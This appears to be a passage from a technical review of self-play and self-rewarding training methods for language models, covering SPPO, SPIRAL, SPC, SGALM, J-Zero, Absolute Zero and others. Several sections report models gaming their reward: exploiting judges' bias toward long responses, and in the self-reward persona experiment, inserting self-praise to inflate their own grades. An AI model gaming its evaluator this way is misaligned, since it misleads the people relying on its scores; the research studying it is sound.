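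$$\left(\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}-\eta\Big(P(y\succ\pi_t\mid x)-\tfrac12\Big)\right)^2.$$

SPPO gives each response its own target. A response that wins half of its comparisons should keep its probability, and one that wins more should become more likely. DPO's loss depends only on the gap between two responses, so it can fall while the preferred response becomes less likely, as long as the other response loses even more probability. Li and colleagues group SPPO's squared loss with the bounded rewards of SPIF.

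The experiments used η = 1,000, much larger than the small steps in the proof. With that value, a response with a 60% win rate has a target log-ratio of 100, which means the target probability is e<sup>100</sup> times the previous one. As with SPIN, training presumably stopped long before it reached the targets.

### What the preference model contributes

The outside information in SPPO comes from PairRM, a preference model with 0.4 billion parameters trained on human preference data. In each of three rounds, the language model wrote five responses to each of about 20,000 prompts, and PairRM compared the responses in pairs. Wu and colleagues averaged the results to estimate each response's win rate, then trained the language model on the highest- and lowest-scoring responses. Because PairRM compares responses in pairs instead of scoring each one separately, it can rank A above B, B above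 C, and C above A.

On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's responses with its own, SPPO raised the length-corrected win rate of Mistral-7B-Instruct from 17.1% to 24.8%, 26.9% and then 28.5% over three rounds. Repeated rounds of DPO with the same prompts and preference model peaked at 24.2% and ended at 22.3%. SPPO also raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 22.9% to 38.8%. The comparison with DPO does not show that SPPO did better because it handles circular preferences, since the two losses also differ in other ways.

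A response can also win without being correct. Mistral's average on the Open LLM Leaderboard's six tests rose from 65.74 to 66.75 in two rounds of SPPO and then fell to 66.40. Its accuracy on GSM8K rose from 41.9% to 44.4% and then fell to 42.7%. Wu and colleagues suggest that training on preferences may not improve general abilities and can harm them.

Any bias in the preference model also biases the game. When PairRM compared the final models, it preferred a model trained with IPO, a relative of DPO, to the SPPO model, although the SPPO model did better on AlpacaEval. Wu and colleagues attribute this to PairRM's bias toward long responses. The IPO model's responses averaged 2,760 characters and the SPPO model's averaged 2,163. Even a perfect equilibrium would be an equilibrium only under PairRM's judgments, which approximate human preferences.

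A later variant, *S-SPPO* (2026), adjusts how far a win rate can be from 50% based on how similar the winning and losing responses are in meaning. In the original method, two responses that mean nearly the same thing can still have very different targets if the preference model strongly favors one.

### Keeping earlier models in the game

SPPO's guarantee covers the average of many models, but each round uses only the latest one as the opponent. *Team-Based Self-Play With Dual Adaptive Weighting for Fine-Tuning LLMs* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents TPAW, a method that keeps earlier versions of the model in the game. TPAW builds on SPIN, so the dataset's answers remain the standard and there is no preference model.

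In each round of TPAW, the model's three latest versions generate the rejected answers and serve as separate references. Each answer therefore gets three log-ratio scores, each comparing the model in training with one earlier version, and the loss combines them. The less a score separates the dataset's answer from the generated one, the more weight TPAW gives it. If the three scores separate the answers by margins of 0, 1 and 2, their weights are about 51%, 31% and 19%.

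SPIN and DPO can lower the probability of both answers, and TPAW's second adjustment addresses this. If the dataset's answer is no more likely under the new model than under an earlier version, TPAW multiplies that answer's score by 6, which strengthens the pressure to make it more likely.

After four rounds of training on GSM8K problems, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy rose from 51.3% to 56.9% with TPAW and to 54.6% with SPIN. Removing the earlier versions hurt performance more than removing either weighting scheme. Using more than three versions made performance slightly worse, possibly because the oldest ones write poor answers. Llama-3.1-8B's average over six tests, when trained on UltraChat conversations, peaked at 66.1 in the third round and fell to 65.8 in the fourth. The quality of the dataset still limits what TPAW can achieve.

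### SPIRAL's three games

Training a model on board and card games requires neither a dataset of good answers nor a preference model. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Guertler and colleagues (2025) trained Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Base on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a negotiation game. Tic-tac-toe has no hidden information. Kuhn poker uses only a jack, a queen and a king. Each player gets one card and can check, bet, call or fold. A player who holds the jack and faces a bet loses two chips by calling but one by folding. In the negotiation game, players trade resources that they value differently. A trade can benefit both players, but SPIRAL rewards only winning.

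In SPIRAL, one set of weights plays both sides of a game. The prompt describes the state of the game and specifies whether the model is the first or second player. The model writes its reasoning and then a move, and a game program updates the state and prompts the model again as the other player. The winner gets a reward of +1 and the loser −1, or both get 0 for a draw. Training then makes everything the winner wrote more likely and everything the loser wrote less likely. Unlike in Samuel's checkers program, both players improve with every update.

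### A baseline for each role

The first player in tic-tac-toe has an advantage, and the two roles in Kuhn poker have different information. A win may therefore reflect the role more than the quality of play. Role-conditioned advantage estimation corrects for this by keeping a running average of the reward, *b*, for each game *G* and role *p*, and subtracting it from the result *R*:

$$b_{G,p}\leftarrow 0.95\,b_{G,p}+0.05\,R_p,\qquad A_{G,p}=R_p-b_{G,p}.$$

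Late in one SPIRAL run, the first player won 62.4% of games. If that were the win rate for one type of game, the baselines would settle near +0.25 for the first player and −0.25 for the second. A win would then have an advantage of 0.75 for the first player and 1.25 for the second, who had the harder task. Without baselines, a win by either player would count as +1, and training would on average favor whatever the first player wrote, even if the second had played just as well.

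When Liu and colleagues removed the baselines, the model gradually stopped writing out its reasoning, a failure they call thinking collapse. Its math score fell from 35% to 12% at around step 150 of 400. The gradients swung wildly and then dropped almost to zero after step 200, so further training could do little to reverse the decline. With the baselines, the gradients remained stable. The game's rules determined the winner correctly in both cases, so a reliable outside check was not enough to keep training stable.

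### From poker to mathematics

Training on Kuhn poker alone raised the model's average score by 8.6 percentage points on six math tests and by 8.4 on two tests of general reasoning. The average over all eight rose from 32.9 to 41.6. For comparison, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on 25,000 winning games that Qwen3-32B, a larger and stronger model, had played against itself. This raised the average to only 39.7.

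A revised version of the paper re-evaluated the models and added comparisons:

| Training of Qwen3-4B-Base | Average on eight tests |
|---|---|
| None | 34.0 |
| Imitating expert games of Kuhn poker | 37.4 |
| Imitating 25,000 expert games of several kinds | 39.7 |
| Kuhn poker against Mistral Small 3 | 29.6 |
| Kuhn poker against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 33.4 |
| Kuhn poker against itself | 43.4 |
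| All three games against itself | 44.5 |
| Reinforcement learning on math problems | 46.0 |

Training against a fixed opponent worked poorly. The model's win rate against Gemini rose from 0% at step 16 to 62.5% at step 384, but it seems to have learned mainly how to exploit that opponent. In self-play, its win rate against the version from 16 steps earlier stayed between 50% and 53%, so the games remained challenging. Training collapsed when the opponent made random but valid moves. The untrained model often made invalid moves, and it could earn a reward only by getting through a whole game without one.

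Liu and colleagues think poker helps with mathematics because habits of reasoning carry over from one domain to the other. They had GPT-4.1 look for such habits in 290 games and 46,792 math solutions. By the end of training, case-by-case analysis appeared in 72% of the games and 71% of the solutions. Calculations of expected value rose from 15% to 78% in the games, but only from 12% to 28% in the solutions. These counts are consistent with the explanation, but they can't show that the habits caused the higher scores.

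Another possibility is that the base model could already solve more math problems than its scores suggested, and that the games trained it to organize and finish its answers. At the start of training, games averaged 1.7 moves, probably because invalid moves ended them, and the model used about 4,060 tokens of reasoning per move. By step 128, games averaged 7.6 moves, with about 1,610 tokens per move. The size of the gain also depends on how the untrained model is tested. Its score on MATH500, a set of competition problems, was 65.8 in the first version of the paper and 73.4 in the revision. The trained model scored 76.4 in both, so the gain shrank from 10.6 points to 3.0.

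Models with more prior training gained much less. Self-play on all three games raised the average by 10.1 points for Qwen3-8B-Base, but by only 2.0 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 1.4 for a version of Qwen already trained to reason. Still, better formatting is unlikely to explain all of the gains. Playing against Gemini also gave the model practice in making valid moves, yet its test scores did not improve. Applying SPIRAL after reinforcement learning on math problems also raised the average further, from 46.0 to 47.9.

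Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026) found similar transfer in *MARSHAL*, where they also trained models through self-play in strategic games. They name estimating a separate advantage for each agent as one of the main difficulties. When they used their trained model in systems of several cooperating models, scores rose by up to 10.0% on AIME, a math competition, and by 3.5% on average. This supports the general idea that games can improve reasoning, but it doesn't test the claim about Kuhn poker.

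### When both players can gain

In a two-player constant-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a player at least its equilibrium payoff, whatever the opponent does. Most conversations are not contests, and games in which the players share interests offer no such guarantee. For example, two drivers are safe if both keep left and equally safe if both keep right, so each convention is an equilibrium. A program that has practiced only with copies of itself may learn to keep left and then crash when it meets people who keep right.

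Language offers endless conventions of this kind. Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, note that earlier agents trained through self-play had invented codes that people couldn't understand. To see how the type of game matters, they used Deal or No Deal, in which two players discuss how to divide a few books, hats and balls. Each player has private values for the items, worth at most 10 points in total. Both then submit proposals, and if these don't match, neither player scores. The researchers changed the game by changing one number, λ, in the first player's reward:

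$$R_1=X+\lambda Y,$$

where *X* and *Y* are the two players' own scores. With λ = 1 the players share all their points, with λ = 0 each keeps its own, and with λ = −1 the game is zero-sum. If a deal gives one player 8 points and the other 5, the first player's reward is 13, 8 or 3.

In each round, two copies of GPT-3.5 played 500 games, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on the dialogues with above-average rewards. After up to ten rounds, the model's average score when playing with itself rose from 0.7 to 12.1 in the cooperative game and from 0.4 to 5.8 in the version where each player kept its own points. With human partners, the scores rose from 4.6 to 11.6 and from 0.8 to 4.9, respectively. Self-play can therefore work without a guarantee that it will, at least when the model already writes ordinary English.

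Most of the improvement came from learning to follow the rules. At first, two copies reached a valid agreement in 6.8% of games, and they often made up items or changed the items' values. After training, they reached one in more than 90%. Liao and colleagues found no sign that the model had learned sophisticated negotiating tactics. When they fine-tuned the model on games played by GPT-4 before self-play, self-play added much less, raising its score in cooperative games with people from 11.0 to 11.7.

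The model also cooperated better with itself than with people. In 89.6% of cooperative games between two trained copies, the players found a deal that couldn't be improved for one without hurting the other, compared with 38.0% when one player was human. Human mistakes explain part of this gap, but the copies may also have come to rely on shared habits.

The zero-sum version had the worst results, even though self-play has the strongest theoretical support in zero-sum games. The copies learned to reach agreements with each other, but the model did not improve against GPT-4 and routinely failed to reach agreements with people. The theory holds only if training finds an equilibrium, and a few rounds of imitating selected dialogues apparently didn't find one. Perfectly rational players also gain nothing by talking in a zero-sum game, since neither has a reason to help the other. SPIRAL did better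 with its own zero-sum negotiation game, raising its win rate against Gemini from 15.6% to 33.2%. This may be because it updated the model continually and trained it on losses as well as wins, but the two games also have different rules.

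## The model as its own critic: self-rewarding models and SPC

The rules of a game decide the outcomes in SPIRAL, and a separate preference model estimates the win rates in SPPO. A language model can also be prompted to grade its own answers. This takes few extra resources and works for any kind of question, and the model's grading may improve along with its answers. But the gaps in knowledge that lead a model to write a wrong answer may also lead it to approve that answer.

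### Self-Rewarding Language Models

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) used Meta's Llama 2 70B both to write responses and to judge them. Under their judging prompt, a response can earn five points, one each for relevance, covering much of the question, answering its basic elements usefully, clarity and organization, and expert knowledge without padding. The model writes a short justification and then a score. Before any training in judging, it agreed with human rankings on 65.1% of pairs with this prompt, but on only 26.6% with one that described five grades of quality instead.

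In each round, a fixed model writes new prompts. The model in training writes four responses to each prompt and scores every response three times. If the average scores are 4.3, 4.0, 3.7 and 2.7, the first and last responses become a preference pair, and the middle two go unused. DPO trains the model on these pairs, and the updated model writes and scores the responses for the next round.

| | Before self-rewarding | Round 1 | Round 2 |
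|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 9.94% | 15.38% | 20.44% |
| Agreement with human rankings when judging | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Average response length (characters) | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| Accuracy on GSM8K | 60.27% | 59.29% | 57.70% |

The model became a better judge even though the self-made pairs contained no examples of judging. But most of its improvement came from earlier training that relied on human rankings. Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 1,630 sample evaluations written by an earlier version, keeping only those whose scores matched the human rankings. This raised its accuracy as a judge from 65.1% to 78.7%, and two rounds of self-rewarding then added three points. They also used Claude 2, another company's model, to help decide when to stop each round of training.

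Responses more than doubled in length, and judges tend to prefer long responses, so length may explain part of the higher win rate. The researchers also preferred the later models in a blind comparison on 50 prompts. They ran only two self-rewarding rounds with one model, and left open whether the model could learn to exploit its own scoring.

*Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) notes that self-rewarding methods perform poorly in mathematics, and has the model judge each step of a solution instead of the whole response.

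### The generation–verification gap

Training on self-assigned scores can help only if the responses that score well are better than the model's typical response. *Mind the Gap* (2024) treats this as a property of the model, the generation–verification gap. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) defines the gap for questions with one correct answer, *y*\*. A model with weights θ is right with probability

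$$\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{gen}}=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}(y=y^*)\big].$$

If a verifier *f* then chooses one of *n* sampled answers, the choice is right with probability

$$\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{ver}}=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}\big(f(x,\{y^{(1)},\dots,y^{(n)}\})=y^*\big)\big].$$

The gap is positive when the second number is larger. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time and writes two answers. Both are right 36% of the time, and exactly one is right 48% of the time. If the model picks the right answer from a mixed pair 80% of the time, its choice is right 36% + 0.8 × 48% ≈ 74% of the time. If it picks at random, the figure stays at 60%, and if it picks correctly only 40% of the time, the figure falls to 55%. In this sense, the model is more reliable at judging than at producing whenever it compares its own answers better than chance. The answers also have to differ. *Mind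 the Gap* points out that a model that always picks the most likely next token can't improve this way, because all its samples are identical.

There is good evidence for a gap between checking and solving in mathematics and logic. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* found that on three test sets, a model's most common answer across its samples was right more often than a single sample. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) used the problem of finding a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start, which computer scientists widely believe is easier to check than to solve. The researchers trained language models as implicit reward models, whose scores come from their own probabilities, as in DPO. The models learned to recognize valid routes accurately but could not produce them.

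The evidence is mixed for factual questions. A model cannot work out the year of an obscure treaty by checking its reasoning, and an earlier study found no gap for Qwen-2 on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. *The Future of Facts* (2026) disputes that this result generalizes to all facts, and suggests that the gap depends on how well the training data covered them. It also cites work in which models were better at producing outputs than at judging them, and a theoretical account in which the gap shrinks as a model repeatedly uses it to improve itself.

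Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports on a 2026 study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, which found that greater capability did not reduce a judge model's bias toward its own work and sometimes increased it.

A model that judges its own responses can reinforce its mistakes, and this is clearest when the reward depends only on the model's confidence. In one version of the theory in *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), a response's reward is its log-probability under the current model. Training then fits the change in the log-odds between two responses to their existing log-odds. With a penalty strength of 1 and an exact fit, this squares the odds. If the model gives two answers in a 70:30 ratio, the ratio becomes 4,900:900, and the first answer's probability rises to 84%. This improves the model if the first answer is right but makes it worse if that answer is wrong. *Breaking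 the Self-Confirming Loop* studies how reinforcement learning can strengthen wrong answers, and finds an imbalance between how much models overrate wrong answers and how much they underrate right ones.

### SPC's sneaky generator

If self-improvement depends on good judging, one option is to train the judge directly. In *SPC* (self-play critic), Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for opposite roles in a self-adversarial game. The "sneaky generator" rewrites a correct step in a mathematical solution to introduce an error. The critic reads the problem and the solution up to that step, writes a brief analysis, and decides whether the step is correct.

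Before self-play, both copies trained on examples built from PRM800K, a dataset of solution steps that people had marked as right or wrong. For the generator, GPT-4 wrote out how to turn right steps into wrong ones, using five common types of error. For the critic, a reasoning model wrote long critiques and GPT-4 shortened them. The researchers kept about 21,800 critiques whose verdicts matched the human labels.

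In the game, several other language models write the solutions. Suppose one of them correctly says that a 25% discount on a $40 coat is $10, and the sneaky generator changes this to $25. No program can directly check whether the new sentence is wrong, so Chen and colleagues test whether it leads to wrong answers. The model that wrote the solution continues several times from the original step and several times from the altered one. The altered step enters the game only if at least 75% of the continuations from the original step reach the right answer and none of those from the altered step do.

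This check needs only the final answer to each problem, which is far easier to obtain than a label for every step. But because it judges a step by its effect on the solver's result, it can misjudge whether the step is correct. It rejects a real mistake if the solver sometimes corrects it, and it could accept a valid step that confuses the solver.

| What happens to the altered step | Generator's reward | Critic's reward |
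|---|---|---|
| It fails the check | −1 | – |
| It passes, and the critic catches the error | −1 | +1 |
| It passes, and the critic misses the error | +1 | −1 |

The critic also judges unaltered steps, because otherwise it could win every game by rejecting everything. Its reward is +1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one.

The generator's training data contains equal numbers of the three outcomes in the table, so the average reward is −1/3. Training subtracts this average, which gives a successful deception an advantage of +4/3 and each kind of failure an advantage of −2/3, before a KL penalty for moving away from the initial model. When Chen and colleagues left out the steps that had failed the check, the generator's share of valid errors fell to 12.1%, from 21.5% before self-play. With all three kinds of example, the share reached 33.6% after two rounds.

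Half of the critic's training examples are right verdicts and half are wrong ones. Where possible, the researchers paired a right and a wrong verdict on the same step, so that the difference between them could not come from one step being easier. Pairing raised the critic's first-round score on ProcessBench, a test of finding errors in mathematical reasoning, from 75.0% to 76.8%.

### Why the opponent has to be beatable but not weak

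After the first round, the critic had improved faster than the generator, which now fooled it only 13.2% of the time. Adding data from this game to the first round's data reduced the critic's ProcessBench score from 76.8% to 72.0%. Chen and colleagues suspect overfitting. They then paired the new generator with the original critic, which it fooled 32.5% of the time. Training the original critic on data from this pairing and the first round produced a critic that scored 77.7%.

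Using the older critic gave a more even mix of wins and losses, but the experiment covers only one model and one extra round, so it can't show how balanced a game should be.

| Critic | ProcessBench | PRM800K | DeltaBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with no training as a critic | 62.8 | 52.8 | 48.2 |
| SPC before self-play | 70.8 | 71.0 | 54.9 |
| SPC after one round | 76.8 | 72.8 | 58.8 |
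| SPC after two rounds | 77.7 | 75.8 | 60.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 75.2 | 71.4 | 50.9 |

All three tests contain equal numbers of correct and incorrect steps, so random verdicts would score about 50. On the PRM800K test, the initial training on human labels and other models' critiques added 18.2 points, and self-play added another 4.8. On ProcessBench, the initial training added 8.0 points and self-play added 6.9. Self-play therefore added to what the critic had learned from these outside sources, without new step labels.

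On DeltaBench, which contains the long, winding solutions of reasoning models, the critic became more accurate on average but missed more errors. Over the two rounds of self-play, the share of correct steps it accepted rose from 45.9% to 68.2%, while the share of errors it caught fell from 64.0% to 52.8%.

A critic can also help without further training of the model it criticizes. Chen and colleagues had SPC check each step as another model solved a problem, and the solver rewrote a rejected step up to five times. This raised Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's accuracy on MATH500 from 78.0% to 83.0%. When the solver made five attempts and took the most common answer, adding SPC raised its accuracy from 82.0% to 85.2%. On AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems, the same addition raised accuracy from 16.7% to 23.3%, a difference of two problems. For a distilled DeepSeek reasoning model, using SPC without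 voting lowered the AIME score from 53.8% to 52.6%.

### One set of weights as forger and detective

SPC's two roles have separate weights after the initial fine-tuning. *Self-Generative Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (Wu, Wang and Yao, 2026) instead introduces SGALM, a GAN whose generator and discriminator are the same language model, with one set of weights but different prompts.

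As the generator, the model sees four real examples from a dataset, such as math problems with solutions, and writes a new one. As the discriminator, it sees a single example and has to answer "Real" or "Fake". The score *D* is the probability of "Real" divided by the combined probability of the two words. If they have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, the score is 0.75. The game is the standard one for GANs:

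$$\min_G\max_D\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\text{data}}[\log D(z)]+\mathbb{E}_{z'\sim G}[\log(1-D(z'))].$$

Because the generator and discriminator share weights, the model could make the discriminator's job easier by writing worse forgeries. To prevent this, each update trains one role and treats the other as a frozen copy. The best possible discriminator outputs *p*<sub>data</sub>/(*p*<sub>data</sub> + *p*<sub>G</sub>), which is one half everywhere once the forgeries match the data. Like SPIN, SGALM therefore trains the model toward the distribution of its dataset, and the proof that it reaches that distribution assumes unlimited model capacity.

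Wu and colleagues object that SPIN penalizes correct answers just for being worded differently from the dataset's. SGALM reduces this problem because it gives generated examples a higher reward the more convincingly they pass as real, and because the model also writes new questions. But the discriminator still learns from labels for where each example came from, so it counts a correct solution as fake if it sounds machine-written.

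That is close to what happened. Before training, the model gave real and generated examples almost the same average score, 0.99. After one round, it scored real examples above 0.9 and generated ones below 0.2, although the researchers could not see what distinguished them. Earlier text GANs often failed at this point. SGALM standardizes the scores within each batch, much as GRPO does, so the generator learns from which generated examples score higher than others.

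SGALM raised Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's accuracy on GSM8K from 67.95% to 72.71%, compared with 69.29% for SPIN and 68.83% for self-rewarding. Training only the discriminator raised it to 69.83%, so learning to tell real solutions from fake ones improved the model's own solutions somewhat. Using two separate models gave almost the same GSM8K accuracy, 72.65%. On Python programming problems, the separate models scored higher than the shared one, 76.26% against 75.10%, though the margins of error overlap.

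The discriminator also worked as a filter. Wu and colleagues had a trained SGALM model write eight times as many math problems as they needed and kept the one-eighth with the highest "Real" scores. A smaller model reached 57.16% on GSM8K after fine-tuning on the real data alone, and 59.73% with four times as many synthetic examples added. Adding the same number of unfiltered examples from the original model instead lowered its accuracy to 54.25%.

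### Training the judge inside the loop

A fixed judge becomes less useful as the writer improves. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *G-Zero*, argue that such a judge limits how good the writer can become, and that the writer learns to exploit the judge's taste for long or neatly formatted responses. Their own method has no judge. A proposer writes a question *q* and a hint *h*, and a generator answers both with and without the hint. The proposer's reward, apart from penalties for long hints and repeated questions, is the average drop per token in the log-probability of the unaided answer *a* when the generator sees the hint:

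$$\delta=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\log p(a_t\mid q,a_{<t})-\log p(a_t\mid q,h,a_{<t})\big].$$

If the hint halves the probability of every token, δ is 0.69. DPO then trains the generator to prefer its hinted answer to its unaided one. The hinted copy resembles a self-teacher because it has privileged context, but it supplies a whole response instead of a probability for every token. A large δ shows only that the hint changed the answer, and a misleading hint can do that too. Huang and colleagues keep the half of the pairs with the smaller shifts, partly to keep training stable, and their theoretical guarantee requires that hinted answers usually be better.

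*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) keeps the judge and trains it along with the proposer and solver. The proposer's reward is 1 minus the judge's average score for the solver's answers, with a penalty for repetitive tasks. The solver's reward is the judge's score. Training uses the tasks on which that score varies most between answers.

Chu and colleagues train the judge on pairs of answers in which one should be better because of how the models produced it. Training the judge on its own scores would reinforce its biases. In the first type of pair, the solver's answer should be better than the proposer's answer to the same task, because only the solver has trained to answer well. In the second, the proposer splits a task into parts, the solver answers each part, and the proposer combines the results. The combined answer should be better than the one the solver gives in a single attempt.

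These assumptions are not always true. When Claude Opus 4.8 compared the answers, it preferred the solver's to the proposer's 87.9% of the time in the first round and about 66% later on. It preferred the combined answers only 21.1% of the time in the first round and less than half the time until the fourth, so most labels of the second type were wrong by Claude's judgment in the early rounds. The combined answers later won 70% to 80% of comparisons, once the solver had become good enough at the parts for splitting a task to help.

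With Qwen3-4B-Base, J-Zero improved for all ten rounds the researchers ran, while G-Zero and R-Zero (which marks answers by majority vote) peaked after two.

| Average score | Tasks with checkable answers | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 44.91 | 9.58 |
| G-Zero | 47.41 | 10.89 |
| R-Zero | 49.64 | 12.66 |
| J-Zero with a frozen judge | 52.72 | 16.37 |
| J-Zero | 54.38 | 20.81 |

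With the frozen judge, scores rose for about three rounds and then leveled off. Chu and colleagues conclude that the solver had reached the limit of what that judge could distinguish. Updating the judge helped most on open-ended tasks, where it added 4.44 points.

But the judge also depended heavily on outside data. It started as Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model with eight billion parameters, twice as many as the solver. Its developers had trained it on preference data selected by people and AI systems together. Neither R-Zero nor G-Zero had such a model. Even with the judge frozen, J-Zero beat R-Zero by 3.08 points on checkable tasks, about two-thirds of its lead when the judge was also trained. "Zero data" in the paper's title refers to the tasks and labels made during self-play, not to the earlier human judgments that partly shaped the reward model.

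### Sixty runs of a model that chose its own reward

*Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) removed nearly every outside standard for judging answers. The October 2026 experiment trained Qwen3.5-2B, a small chat model, on 2,400 prompts, mostly about the model itself: its feelings, its character, AI risk and moral dilemmas. After each answer, the model gave itself a reward from 0 to 9, with no criteria to follow, and GRPO trained it on that reward. In 30 runs, the follow-up prompt said that the model was in training and could shape itself. In the other 30, the prompt contained only a request for a grade.

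All 60 runs began with the same weights and used the same prompts in the same order, yet they ended with noticeably different personas. Some models claimed humanlike feelings, and others wrote about bliss or love for the universe. One became a Party loyalist, and another produced incoherent strings of hyphenated words. The original model always identified itself as Qwen3.5, made by Alibaba, while trained versions gave various names, including Llama-3 and the Guardian Angel of China.

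In some runs, the model learned to inflate its own grades. One model began to state in its answers that they were complete and deserved "a full Band 10/10". The rating reply was rewarded only for containing a valid rating, so training never directly rewarded a high one. But training did reinforce answers that the model then rated highly, and including self-praise was one way to raise an answer's rating.

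The way GRPO works may help explain why the runs diverged. If the more emotional of the 16 answers to a prompt happen to receive a 9 and the others an 8, training makes emotional answers more common. Without criteria for a good answer, nothing corrects this accident, and each run can amplify a different one. Zhong did not test this explanation.

Zhong calls the work mostly a toy project and did not test how most of the design choices affected the results. The models' claims about themselves are especially hard to interpret. The original model always denied having feelings, being conscious or suffering, while many trained versions claimed feelings or consciousness and a few claimed to suffer. But many of them had also learned to answer "Yes" to almost any question, so Zhong separately analyzed the models that did not do this excessively. Zhong thinks a model this small probably isn't a moral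 patient, a being whose interests matter for their own sake, but adds that nobody yet understands the question well.

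## Absolute Zero and SGS: self-set tasks checked by a program

A model that grades its own answers may approve its own mistakes. If the question is what a computer program returns, running the program gives the correct answer. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses this to train a language model. One copy of the model, the proposer, writes small Python programs, and another copy, the solver, answers questions about them. A Python interpreter determines the right answers, so the reward doesn't depend on the model's judgment, and nobody has to write tasks or solutions by hand. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) introduces self-guided self-play (SGS), which runs a similar loop for much longer on mathematical theorems, with a proof checker in place of the interpreter.

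### Three questions about one program

Each task in Zhao and colleagues' Absolute Zero Reasoner involves a program, an input and the output the program returns. The solver sees part of this and has to supply the rest. For example, the following function adds up the odd numbers in a list, so the input [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] gives the output 9.

```python
def f(numbers):
    return sum(n for n in numbers if n % 2 == 1)
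```

| Task | What the solver sees | What it must supply | Answers that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | The program and the input | The output | 9 |
| Abduction | The program and the output | An input | [9], or any other list whose odd numbers add up to 9 |
| Induction | Some inputs with their outputs, and a short description | A program | Any program that also gives the right outputs for a set of hidden inputs |

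For deduction and abduction, the proposer writes both the program and the input. For induction, it takes an existing program and writes new inputs and a description. The solver sees half of the resulting input–output pairs and writes a program, which the interpreter tests on the other half, so a program that only lists the visible outputs fails.

The proposer's prompt includes six earlier tasks from a growing pool and a request for something different. The pool began with one program, which returns its input unchanged, and the untrained model used it to write the first batch of tasks.

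A new task must pass a data gate to enter the pool. Its program must run without an error and return a result. The program may not use certain Python modules, such as those that could interfere with the computer running it. It must also return the same output every time, because otherwise the task would have no single right answer. Zhao and colleagues check this by running each program twice. A program that returned the result of a coin flip would pass this check half the time, but the forbidden modules include Python's random-number generator. A later controlled experiment removed the execution check to see how much the loop depends on it.

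### The learnability reward

The solver attempts each new task eight times, and the proposer's reward depends on the share of right answers, *s*:

$$r_{\text{propose}}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } s=0 \text{ or } s=1,\\ 1-s & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Setting a task earns no reward if the solver always or never gets it right, because the solver has little to learn from such a task, and one it never gets right may be impossible.

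The largest possible reward, 0.875, goes to a task that the solver gets right once in eight attempts. Almost impossible tasks have a low average reward because the solver usually fails them all eight times, which gives the proposer nothing. If the solver's true chance of success is *p*, the proposer's average reward is (1 − *p*) − (1 − *p*)<sup>8</sup>. That is 0.07 when *p* is 1% and 0.50 when *p* is 50%. It peaks at 0.65, when *p* is about 26%, so the formula favors tasks that are hard but well within the solver's ability.

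The same weights play both roles, and each training step updates them on proposals and solutions for all three kinds of task. This gives six combinations of task and role, whose typical rewards can differ widely. Like SPIRAL, which keeps a separate baseline for each player, the Absolute Zero Reasoner compares each response only with others of its own kind:

$$A=\frac{r-\mu_{\text{task, role}}}{\sigma_{\text{task, role}}},$$

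where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation for that combination. Suppose deduction proposals earn 0.3 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2. A proposal that earns 0.5 then has an advantage of +1. If solutions average 0.8, a single baseline for both roles could make that proposal look worse than average, and training would discourage it.

### Results without human-written tasks

Zhao and colleagues tested the models on three sets of programming problems and six sets of math problems. The overall score is the average of the programming and math scores.

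| Model | Programming | Math | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 | 16.0 → 19.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 | 35.0 → 40.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.0 → 55.2 | 27.5 → 38.4 | 39.8 → 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 | 40.2 → 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 | 40.1 → 53.3 |

The trained Coder-7B model scored 1.8 points higher than the best earlier model of its size trained by reinforcement learning on human-written problems, but the two started from different versions of Qwen2.5. Among models that started from the plain Qwen2.5-7B, one trained on 57,000 science and math problems scored 48.6, the Absolute Zero Reasoner scored 46.8, and one trained on 8,500 math problems scored 46.3. Among models that started from Coder-7B, the Absolute Zero Reasoner led by about six points.

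Math scores rose more than programming scores, although the loop contained no explicit math problems. In models trained on human-written programming problems, math scores rose by only 0.65 points on average. Part of the difference may come from abilities that the Coder models already had but did not show before self-play. The 14-billion-parameter Coder model initially scored lower in math than the 7-billion-parameter one. It probably didn't know less mathematics, so its low score may reflect how it answered. Any reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks could improve the way it answers.

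Zhao and colleagues then removed parts of the method in experiments with Qwen2.5-7B. With only deduction tasks, the overall score fell from 46.8 to 43.3. It fell to 43.8 both without induction tasks and when the proposer's prompt left out earlier tasks.

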